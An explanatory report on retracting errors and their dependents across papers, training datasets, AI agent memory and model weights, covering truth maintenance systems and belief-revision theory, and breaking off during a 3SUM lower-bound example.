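# Tracing and Withdrawing What Depends on an Error: Retraction in AI Reasoning, Datasets and Model Weights

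## What a retraction is and what it has to reach

Retracting a claim means withdrawing it as support for anything else, without asserting that it is false. Journals retract papers, and logicians and computer scientists study the same operation on sets of beliefs and on databases. Retraction matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems learn from published text, store conclusions they draw from it, and write new text on which developers train further systems. When a document, a dataset entry or an AI output turns out to be wrong, other things may already depend on it. In this report, the source is the faulty item, and a dependent is anything that people or programs produced with its help, directly or through intermediate steps.

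In a hypothetical case, a journal withdraws a paper because it gives a wrong dose. By then the error has passed along six links, and each needs its own repair.

1. A paper gives the daily dose of a drug as 40 milligrams, although the trial behind it used 4. Once the journal withdraws the paper, it has to mark every version it hosts and tell the databases that list it.
2. A company that sells tables of drug facts has copied "40 mg" into a row. Somebody there must learn of the withdrawal, find the row, blank or flag it, and then reach the customers who downloaded the table earlier.
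3. A developer has trained a language model on the table along with a great deal of other text. The model contains no row to blank. Either the numbers inside it have to change, or some check outside it has to catch the dose on the way out.
4. A hospital pharmacy runs an AI agent on that model, that is, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks and keeps notes between them. The agent has stored the conclusion "one 40 mg tablet is a normal daily dose". The note needs a fresh check, but it does not mention the paper, which the agent never opened.
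5. A pharmacist has repeated the conclusion in a report on next year's purchasing. The report needs an amendment, and its author would have to hear about a retraction in a journal that the report does not cite.
6. A second developer has trained another model on a collection of web pages that includes the report. To repair this model, the developer would have to know that an ordinary purchasing report goes back to the withdrawn paper.

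The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a real example of an error that spread through AI training data. No such technique exists. A scan of two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* apparently joined words from neighbouring columns to produce the phrase. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* describes how it entered AI training data and reappeared in later outputs. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, researchers who used language models to help write their papers then published it. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reports that some publishers retracted the affected papers and others defended them, while Elsevier at first defended the term and only later issued a correction.

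### Retraction, deletion, correction and negation

Any of these four operations can follow the discovery of an error. Applied to the dataset row at link 2, they come out differently.

| Operation | The row afterwards | What a user of the table may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | "40 mg", with a mark of withdrawal | Nothing about the dose |
| Deletion | No row | Nothing about the dose, and no warning to anyone who copied it |
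| Correction | "4 mg" | The dose is 4 mg |
| Negation | "Not 40 mg" | 40 mg is wrong; the right dose is still unknown |

Journals distinguish retraction from deletion. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), recommendations from the US standards body for libraries and publishers, uses "removal" for cases where a publisher takes down the full text and keeps only the metadata, such as title and authors. Removal is meant for rare cases, such as when a court orders it or the text endangers privacy or public health. A paper with a wrong dose could qualify, because Elsevier's rules, which *Retractions in scientific publishing* sets out, allow removal of an article that might pose a serious health risk if someone acted on it. Removing the paper would protect its future readers, but it would not correct links 2 to 6, and the table company would find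 it harder to work out why its row is wrong.

A correction tells readers what to put in place of an error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) gives the example of an EU directive on working time in road transport. The French text said records must be kept for "at least one year", and the official corrigendum changed this to "at least two years". A retraction provides no replacement, so retracting the source for a dose of "40 mg" leaves the correct dose unresolved. Journals can also retract a paper and republish a repaired version, in which case NISO recommends that the old version keep its retraction label.

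The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) now advises journals not to retract only part of a paper, because readers could not tell which parts still held. A retraction therefore covers the whole paper. If the dose paper also contained a sound measurement of how fast the body clears the drug, retracting the paper removes its support for that measurement as well as for the dose.

COPE's definition says that the findings of a retracted article "cannot be relied upon", which is a weaker claim than that they are false. A retraction notice therefore gives no reason to infer that the opposite of a finding is true. The reasons for retraction also vary widely. Gracia tallied the notices for 12,651 apparent matches between retracted papers and one AI training collection. Errors or unreliable results were among the reasons in 27% of them, paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) or manipulated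 peer review in 22%, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%, with several reasons often given together. A drug dose in a plagiarised paper, for example, may still be correct. COPE's newer guidelines, summarised by Library Learning Space (2025), also tell journals to retract work whose authorship they cannot verify, which is not evidence against the finding itself.

Logicians have an exact notation for the difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), K stands for everything a person accepts, together with all that follows from it. There are three operations on K:

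- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes the sentence p and adds nothing.
- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p is the negation of p. If p is "the dose is not 40 mg", revision withdraws "the dose is 40 mg" and then asserts its denial. Retraction stops after the withdrawal. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* that asserting the denial without the withdrawal leaves both sentences in place, which is a contradiction.

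In the encyclopedia's example, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel. The reader should drop both beliefs, but has no reason to conclude that Cleopatra had no children. That conclusion would also be wrong, since the historical Cleopatra had four.

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, observes that contraction also requires deciding which consequences of the abandoned belief to keep, and that logic alone does not settle such choices. For example, "the dose is 40 mg" implies that the dose is below 100 mg. When the paper reporting the 40 mg dose is withdrawn, someone must decide whether to keep the weaker claim, which happens to be true.

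### Documents, stored conclusions and weights

Dependence is easiest to trace in documents, because many name their sources. Anyone can search reference lists for the dose paper, and a carefully built dataset has a column for the source of each row. Under NISO's table of duties, publishers notify databases and indexing sites, and authors consider telling repositories and preprint servers that may hold copies. The table does not name dataset builders or model developers. At most, they are among the "relevant stakeholders" whom a publisher should consider informing.

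Many copies of a retracted paper don't mention the retraction. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) mentions scholars who open an archived version from before the retraction, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper. The problem is worse in training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. The collection has also lost nearly all its reference lists. Of the 3,001 papers Gracia checked, 3 still had one, so a paper that cited its sources properly in the journal usually no longer does in the training text.

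A stored conclusion is a statement that a program has worked out and kept, like the agent's note at link 4. It may be stored with a justification, which is a record of the premises behind it, or without one. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conclusion stored without a justification can cause an error. An agent checks a software library and notes that it passes. The library passed because one of its components passed, and the component passed because its signing key was valid. Many conversations later, a notice arrives that the key has been revoked. The notice names only the key. When a user next asks the agent to publish the library, the agent finds the old pass in its memory and nothing about the key, so it publishes. The note was true when the agent wrote it. The repair proposed in the paper therefore retracts the old verdict without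 negating it, treating it as unsettled rather than failed until a new check settles it.

UT Austin's *Implementing Retraction* describes two ways to withdraw an item from a database of conclusions. One is to empty the database and re-enter everything except the withdrawn item, which gives the right result but repeats a lot of work for what is usually a small change. The other is to record the sets of statements that led to each conclusion. The system then checks only the conclusions that used the withdrawn item and removes those with no support left.

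A trained model's weights have no citations or justifications attached. They are numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes each as the strength of a connection between two of the model's processing units. Together they determine what the model outputs. Training sets the weights through small adjustments. The training program gives the model an example, measures how far off the output is (the loss), uses the gradient to find which direction each weight would have to move to reduce the loss, and moves every weight a little that way. Each step changes w to w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. A large model goes through billions or trillions of examples.

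Subtracting the training step that a bad row caused does not reliably remove the row's effect on a model, as an example with one weight shows. The weight starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the number in the current row. The first row contains the wrong dose, 40, and moves the weight to 20. The second row contains 4 and moves it to 12. Subtracting the first step, +20, from 12 gives −8, but training without the first row would have given 2. The results differ because the second step started from where the first had left the weight, and in a real model the same holds for every later step. The final weight also doesn't show which rows produced it, since a single row containing 24 would have given 12 too. Tracing a document's influence on the weights, or unlearning it, therefore requires specialised methods.

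Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training on a huge mixed collection produces a general model, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set to adapt it to a task. The wrong dose could enter the weights at either stage. It could also reach the pharmacy without entering the weights, through retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when it receives a question and gives both to the model. If retrieval is the only route, removing the paper from the searchable collection keeps the dose out of new answers. This doesn't remove a dose from the weights, and one system can have it in both places.

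At link 6, the second model learned from a human report built around another model's conclusion. Two other routes would pass the wrong dose on more directly: synthetic data, which is artificially generated material that developers sometimes use for training, and distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. One wrong dose makes up a far larger share of 1,000 examples than of a billion.

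None of this proves that a given error in the training data ends up in the model's answers. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently stating a claim that has since been overturned in the scientific record. But Gracia looked for a link between data and behaviour and found none. A legal language model trained on a collection that includes uncorrected EU law preferred the erroneous wording in 53.0% of test pairs, compared with 54.6% for the base model.

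### Under-retraction and over-retraction

Under-retraction leaves a dependent in use after it has lost its support. In the dose chain, the journal retracts the paper and the table company blanks its row, but the pharmacy's agent keeps using its own note and recommends one 40 mg tablet a day, ten times the dose in the trial. Wang and colleagues measured this failure in long simulated histories, where an agent that stored facts separately in memory published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on.

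Over-retraction means withdrawing something that depended on the error but still has other support. Suppose the agent has a second note, that patients with kidney disease need a smaller dose. Both the paper and the manufacturer's label, which the agent has read, support it. The pharmacy hears of the retraction and, to be safe, deletes every note that mentions the drug. This removes the kidney warning, so the next patient with kidney disease gets the full dose.

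Discarding results broadly after an error requires no record of which ones depend on it. Wang and colleagues found that discarding every stored verdict after any failure was as safe as following the dependencies, but required 32% more checks. That seems acceptable when a program can repeat the checks on demand, but not when the evidence was a clinical trial, which nobody is going to repeat. Filtering a dataset by keyword also discards sound material. ADM+S notes that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would remove the articles that explain the mistake along with those that contain it.

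Language models also over-retract when nobody has told them to wipe anything. Park and colleagues told ten models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. They said that B had priority, asked for a choice, then withdrew that statement and asked again. When B also had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, the models answered correctly only 46.7% of the time, or 74.5% if they first wrote a brief line of reasoning. When the withdrawal changed the right answer, they were correct 93.1% of the time without any written reasoning, so a test with only these cases would have made them look nearly reliable.

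## Truth maintenance systems: recording the reason for each conclusion

A truth maintenance system is a program that stores the justification for each conclusion another program draws and uses these records to work out which conclusions still have support after a change. Jon Doyle built the first system of that name at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977), a one-page summary of the work, describes the basic operation as attaching a justification to a fact, where a "fact" can stand for any component of the program's knowledge.

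Doyle designed the system for programs that solve problems by search. Such a program makes guesses, works out what follows, and frequently has to retract a guess because it has reached a contradiction. Forbus and de Kleer (1993) explain in their textbook, *Building Problem Solvers*, that earlier programs often retracted guesses that had nothing to do with the contradiction, and that this waste prompted the invention. They divide a problem solver into two parts. The inference engine draws conclusions about the subject, such as circuits or drugs, and reports each important one with the premises it used. The truth maintenance system stores these reports and tracks which conclusions currently have support. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, considers this separate module the seminal idea, more than any particular mechanism inside it.

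### Nodes, justifications and legal states

Every item gets a node, which is labeled "in" if the program currently accepts the item and "out" if it does not. Out does not mean false, so a program that has to reason about falsehood creates a second node for the denial. The claim is then true if only its own node is in, false if only the denial is in, contradictory if both are in, and unknown if both are out. When the program retracts "the dose is 40 mg", that node goes out and the node for "the dose is not 40 mg" stays out.

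In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) restates the system in simplified form and writes a justification as a triple (I, O, c). The in-list I and the out-list O are sets of nodes, and c is the consequent, the node that the justification supports. If every node in I is in and every node in O is out, then c must be in.

A justification with an empty out-list is an ordinary inference. A non-empty out-list expresses an exception. For example, "give the standard dose" could have "the patient needs the drug" on its in-list and "the patient has kidney disease" on its out-list, so it holds until somebody learns of the disease. If both lists are empty, c is a premise and holds unconditionally.

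Let R be the set of stored justifications and N the set of nodes that are in. The pair (N, R) is a legal state if it meets two conditions:

1. If (I, O, c) is in R, all of I is in N and none of O is in N, then c is in N.
2. Every node in N has a noncircular argument. This is a finite sequence of nodes and justifications that ends with the node. Each node in the sequence comes after a justification for it, all the nodes on that justification's in-list come earlier still, and none of the nodes on its out-list is in N.

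The first condition prevents over-retraction by requiring every node with working support to be in, and the second prevents under-retraction by not letting a node stay in without support. Both conditions hold only relative to the stored justifications.

### Retracting A, then C

A network of six nodes is enough to show how retraction works. It has four justifications, none with an out-list:

- D follows from A and B.
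- D also follows from C.
- E follows from D.
- F follows from E and A.

A, B and C are assumptions, which here means nodes that the inference engine has switched on without a justification and can switch off again. In the drug case, A could be the withdrawn paper's figure for how fast the body clears the drug, B the fact that the kidneys do most of the clearing, and C the manufacturer's label. D is the conclusion that patients with kidney disease need a smaller dose, E the conclusion that the pharmacy should flag their prescriptions, and F the conclusion that the flag should recommend twelve hours between tablets, an interval calculated from A.

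Forbus and de Kleer give a two-phase algorithm for retraction. For each node that is in by inference, the system records one supporting justification, even if several would work. Suppose the justification recorded for D is the one from A and B, and the inference engine withdraws A.

1. Phase one takes A out, then everything whose remembered support used A. D goes out, and so does F. Since E's support is D, E goes out too.
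2. Phase two goes back over the nodes that phase one took out and checks whether any of their justifications still works. D has one from C, which is in, so D comes back with C as its new support. That brings back E. F needs A as well as E, so it stays out.

If the inference engine then withdraws C, phase one removes D and E. Phase two restores neither, because one justification for D needs A, the other needs C, and both are now out.

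| Node | Start | A withdrawn, phase one | A withdrawn, phase two | C also withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | out | out | out |
| B | in | in | in | in |
| C | in | in | in | out |
| D | in | out | in, from C | out |
| E | in | out | in | out |
| F | in | out | out | out |

A pharmacy that stopped after phase one would lose the kidney warning even though the manufacturer's label still supports it. If the system had recorded C as D's support from the start, phase one would have marked only A and F as out, and the same nodes would have been in at the end. The order of justifications affects which explanation the system gives for a node, but not whether the node is in.

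The phases must stay separate. If the system looked for another justification as soon as a node lost its support, and kept the node if one worked, it could keep nodes that support only each other. Let G be "the ward handbook is right about the maximum dose" and H "the ward poster is right about the maximum dose", and suppose that each document cites the other, so G follows from H and H from G. The inference engine assumes G, which brings H in, and later withdraws the assumption. The merged method would then look for another justification for G, find the one from H, and keep both nodes because H is still in, even though nothing outside the pair supports either.

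The two-phase method first marks both G and H out. When it then checks for support, neither comes back in, because each depends on the other. A state with both nodes in would meet the first condition for a legal state but not the second, because a noncircular argument would have to establish one node before the other. Doyle points out that most problems naturally produce circular justifications, and the system may store them as long as it doesn't count a circle as support.

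The justifications stay in storage after a retraction. If the journal reinstates the paper and the inference engine switches A back on, while B and C are also on, F returns without anyone repeating the calculation. The drawback, Forbus and de Kleer note, is that the database fills up with inactive justifications and facts that may never matter again.

Sometimes the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. If A and B are both true but do not imply D, only that justification should be removed. D, E and F all remain, because C still supports D and A is still available to support F. Withdrawing A instead would needlessly lose F. According to *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017), Doyle's original algorithm had no explicit way to remove a justification. A user could imitate removal by putting an extra node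 on each justification's out-list and later adding that node as a premise, which disables the justification. Beck supplies a direct procedure, which relabels nodes only if the removed justification was the one currently supporting its consequent.

### What exceptions do to retraction

So far each retraction has only taken nodes out, but with out-lists a retraction can also bring nodes in. If "the patient has kidney disease" turns out to come from another patient's file, retracting it restores "give the standard dose". A pharmacist who checks only for withdrawn conclusions would miss the restored dose.

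Out-lists can also allow more than one legal state, or none. Suppose that α holds unless β does, and β holds unless α does. Then a state with only α in is legal, and so is one with only β in. Doyle designed the system to choose a state that differs as little as possible from the current one, but this is hard to compute quickly, so the system only approximates it. If a node holds unless that same node holds, there is no legal state. Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm nevertheless labels such a node "in", and can run forever on some other networks.

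Even deciding whether a network with out-lists has a legal state is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every large network. In typical systems, the worst-case time for an update grows exponentially with the number of beliefs. Forbus and de Kleer call systems with out-lists "surprisingly hard to use" and leave them out of their textbook's programs.

### The assumption-based version

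Doyle's system labels nodes for one set of assumptions at a time and has to relabel them when the set changes. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that instead labels each node with the sets of assumptions from which it follows, so the labels stay the same whichever assumptions a user currently accepts.

To compute the labels, the system first puts each assumption in its own set, so A's label is {A}. For each justification, it then merges one set from each premise's label, in every possible combination, and adds the results to the consequent's label. D gets {A, B} from one justification and {C} from the other. E inherits both sets. F needs E and A, so the system adds A to each of E's sets and gets {A, B} and {A, C}.

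It then drops any set that contains another set in the same label. If somebody recorded that D also follows from B and C together, it would drop {B, C} because {C} is already enough. Each remaining set is minimal, meaning it no longer yields the node if any member is removed.

A node holds if at least one of its sets lies wholly within the assumptions that the user accepts. On the example network, with G as a possible assumption, this gives:

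| Node | Minimal sets of assumptions | Accepting B and C | Accepting only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | {A, B}, {C} | holds | does not hold |
| E | {A, B}, {C} | holds | does not hold |
| F | {A, B}, {A, C} | does not hold | does not hold |
| G | {G} | does not hold | does not hold |
| H | {G} | does not hold | does not hold |

These are the same results that the two-phase algorithm gives, but no node has changed its label. G and H need no special treatment either, because following the circle from G to H and back only produces {G} again.

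The labels also show which conclusions would no longer hold if A were withdrawn, which a user should check before a retraction. Every set for F contains A, so F would no longer hold. D and E each have a set without A, so they would still hold. In Doyle's system, the user would have to withdraw A to find out, then put it back.

This design also tolerates contradictions. In de Kleer's example, A implies b, C implies d, and A and C together imply e. If b and d are then declared incompatible, the system records {A, C} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all hold, and deletes it from every label. Only e loses its support, because b and d each depend on just one of the two assumptions, and the program can keep working with both possibilities.

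### What each design costs

McAllester compares how much computation the two approaches need for networks without exceptions. The simpler one passes labels along the network for a single set of assumptions. This takes time proportional to the total size of the constraints if every constraint is a plain "or" of claims and denials, a form that covers the justifications above. Doyle instead relates the computation to the number of beliefs, and says it grows with the cube of that number in the worst case but is typically much less for an update.

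The assumption-based version can take exponential time and memory, because one node may have exponentially many minimal sets of assumptions. Suppose a conclusion needs twenty facts, and each fact follows from either of two sources. That makes 40 assumptions and 41 justifications, which is a tiny network for one-set labelling. But the conclusion's label must list every way of picking one source for each fact, which makes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) sets. McAllester notes that this growth can occur even in simple networks without circles.

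When the labels in an assumption-based system stay small, looking up an answer is faster than relabelling the network. Some tasks also need the sets of assumptions that the labels hold. Engineers diagnosing a faulty device, for example, want the smallest combinations of faults that would explain what they see. Forbus and de Kleer suggest considering an assumption-based system if a task calls for most or all of the possible solutions, or if assumptions change far more often than the program queries nodes. By the second test, Doyle's design suits retracted papers better, since a pharmacy consults its drug notes every day and their sources are rarely withdrawn.

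The fast method can over-retract because it derives each label from existing labels and a single constraint, so it misses conclusions that need two constraints together. Let P be "the tablets come from the old batch" and Q "the tablets must stay cold". If the network contains the constraints that P implies Q and that not-P implies Q, then Q is true either way. While P is in, the system derives Q. If someone retracts P without asserting not-P, neither constraint applies and Q goes out. McAllester describes this gap as a compromise between functionality and efficiency, since no efficient method can be expected to find everything that follows.

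For some programs, recording reasons takes more computation than it saves. If the inferences are quick, a program can repeat them after a change. Forbus and de Kleer advise against attaching a truth maintenance system to most programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, because it would make them substantially slower on average. Some philosophers go further and doubt that reasons are worth keeping at all.

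### From a contradiction back to its assumptions

Retraction starts from a known error and moves forward to the conclusions that depend on it. Often, though, a person or program first finds that a conclusion is impossible and then has to find the assumption responsible. Dependency-directed backtracking finds that assumption by following the stored justifications backwards. Stallman and Sussman introduced the technique in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*.

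Suppose the inference engine switched on A, B and C in that order, then found that F, the twelve-hour interval, contradicts a hospital rule that it treats as certain. The older method, chronological backtracking, withdraws the most recent assumption, C. This does not remove the contradiction, because D still follows from A and B, and F still follows from E and A. If the program instead traces the justifications back from F, it goes through E and D to A and B. It does not reach C, so it keeps that assumption.

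Withdrawing A takes F out and ends the contradiction. Withdrawing B does not, because C can also support D, so E returns and, with A still in, so does F. Doyle's kind of system traces only the current support for each conclusion, so it may find a second set of assumptions only after the first repair has failed. The assumption-based version lists both sets that support F, {A, B} and {A, C}, from the outset, and A is the only assumption in both. This does not prove that A is wrong, since B and C could both be mistaken, and only evidence from outside the network can settle the question.

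Recording nogoods keeps a program from repeating a failed combination. De Kleer illustrates the savings with a contrived puzzle in which three variables can each be 0 or 1 and each value requires a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations separately takes 24 calculations. Chronological backtracking reduces this to 14, but eight of those are still avoidable.

McAllester is more sceptical about whether this helps search. He knew of no demonstration that jumping back to the responsible choice helps a program that already orders its choices carefully and tests them for consistency as it goes. The number of recorded nogoods can also grow exponentially. His doubts are about speed, though, and someone tracing a wrong dose to its source needs the list of assumptions even if it takes a while to produce.

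Doyle's backtracker overturns only assumptions that depend on an out-list, never premises. Doyle explains that the system leaves a contradiction in place if it follows from premises alone.

### Unrecorded reasons and unread nodes

A truth maintenance system has no access to the meaning of its nodes. In an example from Forbus and de Kleer, one node stands for the rule that graduate students are underpaid and overworked, and another for the fact that Robbie is a graduate student. The system cannot infer from these nodes that Robbie is underpaid, and it can store that conclusion only after the inference engine has drawn it and reported which nodes were used.

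For the same reason, it cannot detect a paraphrase. If the pharmacy has one node for "patients with kidney disease need a smaller dose" and another for "reduce the dose in renal impairment", retracting all the support for the first does not affect the second unless somebody has recorded a connection between them. It also cannot detect a contradiction by itself, so the inference engine has to mark which nodes represent one.

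The pharmacy agent's note that "one 40 mg tablet is a normal daily dose" has no recorded link to the paper. In a truth maintenance system, the agent could enter such a note only as an assumption or a premise, and retracting the paper would not affect it. Somebody could later withdraw an assumption by hand, but in Forbus and de Kleer's program a premise is permanent, so whoever enters an unsourced note also decides whether anyone can withdraw it. Some recent designs for agent memory store justifications to avoid this problem.

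A justification can also include premises that the agent didn't use. Suppose the agent had the paper open while it worked out a conclusion from the manufacturer's label alone, and recorded both as premises. When the journal retracts the paper, the conclusion wrongly goes out. Database lineage carries the same risk, since it lists every input whether or not it mattered. If the agent instead leaves out a premise it did use, the conclusion stays in after that premise is withdrawn.

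## Whether a conclusion should fall when its reason does

A truth maintenance system drops a conclusion when it loses its last working justification. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should do the same. Doyle's 1992 paper is a reply to Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors, who think a rational person need not. He calls their view the coherence approach and the opposing view the foundations approach.

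On the foundations approach, a basic belief needs no support from other beliefs. Any other belief is derived, and a person may hold it only while at least one noncircular argument leads to it from basic beliefs.

The coherence approach has no such division. A person may hold any belief that fits with her other beliefs, wherever it came from. Fitting requires at least consistency, since inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. The approach also calls for conservatism, meaning that someone who has to change her mind should give up as little as she can, because information takes effort to acquire. On these premises, a person need not drop a belief just because she has lost her original reason for it.

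Suppose the withdrawn paper was the pharmacy's only source for "patients with kidney disease need a smaller dose", and nothing else on file conflicts with that claim. Under the foundations approach, the pharmacy removes the claim along with the paper, while under the coherence approach it keeps the claim until it finds evidence against it. Calling the second outcome under-retraction assumes that the foundations approach is right.

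### Contraction without recorded reasons

The main formal theory on the coherence side is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its belief set K contains all its consequences but no record of reasons. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives a malfunctioning measuring instrument as a typical occasion for contraction. The instrument's readings lose their support, although nobody has learned that they are wrong.

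The contraction K ÷ p must be a subset of K that does not imply p and omits nothing unnecessarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to construct it from the remainders, written K⊥p, which are the subsets of K that do not imply p but would if any other element of K were added. A selection function γ picks the best remainders, and the contraction keeps what they have in common: K ÷ p = ∩γ(K⊥p).

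For example, a pharmacist believes that the paper is right and that the label is right, then has to give up the claim that both are. One remainder includes her belief that the paper is right, and another includes her belief that the label is right. If she rates the label higher, she keeps her belief that the label is right. If she rates these two remainders equally and above any other, she is left with the belief that at least one of the two documents is right.

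Gärdenfors proposed that the choice of which beliefs to give up follow their entrenchment, meaning how useful each is in inquiry and deliberation. When someone gives up a belief p that is not a logical truth, they keep another belief q if and only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p.

The entrenchment ordering can partly replace a recorded justification, as Gärdenfors shows with a man called Oscar. Someone believes "it rains today" (r), "Oscar wears his hat" (h) and "if it rains, Oscar wears his hat", and then gives up r. Whether h should go too depends on why Oscar wears the hat. r is equivalent to two claims together, r ∨ h (without rain, he would wear it anyway) and r ∨ ¬h (he wears it only if it rains). AGM's rules make r exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two. If rain is his only reason, r ∨ h is the weaker, so it is only as entrenched as r, and h goes. If he always wears the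 hat, r ∨ h is more entrenched than r, and h stays.

### Objections to recording reasons, and Doyle's replies

Harman's *Change in View* (1986) drew on experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something, and often went on believing it after the evidence for it had been discredited. He and Gärdenfors conclude that people do not keep the records that the foundations approach needs. Doyle accepts the finding but denies that it matters for designing programs, since people may prefer a program that reasons differently from them if they do better with it. For retraction, the finding is closer to an argument for keeping records, because retraction is meant to prevent a belief from persisting after its evidence has been discredited.

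Harman also held that a person may go on accepting something until she has a special reason to stop. Doyle replies that his system can accommodate this principle by adding the justification ({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α) whenever a node α first comes in, which keeps α in until somebody challenges it. This works formally, but it would stop retraction from working at the pharmacy. The kidney claim would stay in after the paper was withdrawn unless somebody counted the withdrawal as a challenge to the claim, which they might not do, because a retraction does not assert that a finding is false.

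Gärdenfors objects that keeping track of sources is "intellectually extremely costly", and that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs would stay justified anyway. Doyle points out that Gärdenfors never compares how much work the two approaches take. Checking a set of sentences for consistency, as AGM requires, can take exponential time. Consulting even a fixed entrenchment ordering can take time exponential in the number of stored beliefs, whereas Doyle's system without exceptions takes cubic time at worst.

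The ordering also has to change as a person draws new inferences. Doyle argues that updating an ordering that captures everything the reasons do must take roughly as much work as updating the reasons themselves, though he admits he has no precise analysis of this. None of this addresses the point that withdrawals are rare. How much that point matters depends on the harm a single missed withdrawal would do, which is slight for Oscar's hat and serious for a tenfold dose.

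If entrenchment already contains the reasons, storing them separately is unnecessary. Gärdenfors argued that it does, using a definition from Wolfgang Spohn: α is a reason for β if K contains both and (α ∨ β) ≤ α, so that giving up α always means giving up β. Doyle's counterexample is a belief with two independent sources. Suppose the paper and the label each support the kidney claim and are equally entrenched. Giving up either one leaves the claim in place, so by this definition neither is a reason for it. Gärdenfors himself noted another flaw, that the definition allows reasons to be circular. Doyle sketched a way to derive entrenchment from reasons instead, but left open whether either theory contains the other.

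Del Val (1994), in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, answered that question by proving that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. This weakens the objection that reasons are superfluous, because the same objection would then apply to entrenchment. Equivalent representations can still differ greatly in size and speed. The proof also doesn't settle what happens to the kidney claim, because somebody still has to supply either a justification or a rank. Doyle argues that a justification is easier to supply because a new inference already has that form. A justification also names the paper, so a retraction notice can be matched to it directly.

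### The recovery postulate

Recovery is the AGM postulate that fits retraction worst. Formally, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so anyone who gives up p and then accepts it again regains all her original beliefs. This is reasonable if someone stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds the dollar.

Recovery fails on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of the Cleopatra novel. A reader believes from the book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). When she learns that the book is fiction, she contracts by s ∨ d, "Cleopatra had a child". A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra had a child, so she adds s ∨ d. Recovery restores her beliefs in both s and d, though the new source mentioned neither a son nor a daughter.

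They return because the contraction left a conditional behind. K contained s, which implies "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", so K contained that conditional too. Adding the conditional to a set that does not imply s ∨ d cannot make the set imply it, so a contraction that removes only what it must keeps the conditional. When the reader learns that Cleopatra had a child, she can therefore infer that Cleopatra had a son. But the reader believed the conditional only because of the novel. A system that recorded justifications would withdraw s and d along with the book, and the new source would then support only s ∨ d.

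The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example. Someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer, then learns that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, recovery requires the person to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

One way to avoid recovery is to store a belief base, a set of sentences that need not contain all its consequences. If the base holds only s and d, contracting by s ∨ d empties it, and adding s ∨ d back restores neither s nor d. Another is severe withdrawal, which, when withdrawing p, keeps q only if q is more entrenched than p. But this removes too much. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without losing the other.

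### Lower bounds that lost their premise

A large real case arose in theoretical computer science in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no algorithm can solve the problem in O(n^(2−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with algorithms that take O(n^1.9992) and O(n^2.9995) steps, respectively. Anthropic's model Claude had discovered the underlying algorithm. For years, researchers had used the two hypotheses as premises for conditional lower bounds, which are proofs that some other problem is slow to solve if the hypothesis holds.

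One of these bounds is about moving a rod through a plane with n straight obstacles. Known algorithms for planning the motion take about n² steps, and Gajentaan and Overmars proved that a substantially faster one would refute the 3SUM hypothesis. Fischer (2026) explains the proof in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*. If numbers a, c and b are placed at heights 0, 1 and 2, the three points lie on a straight line exactly when a + b = 2c, and finding such a triple is equivalent to 3SUM. The proof turns each height into a wall with a small hole at every number, so holes at 3, 5 and 7 on successive walls line up because 3 + 7 = 2 × 5. A rod too long to fit between the outer walls can cross only by passing through all three walls at once, which requires three holes in a line. A substantially faster algorithm for planning the rod's motion would therefore solve 3SUM faster than the hypothesis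 allows.

As a justification, the bound has two premises:

- H: 3SUM takes about n² steps.
- R: a substantially faster rod planner would give a substantially faster 3SUM algorithm.
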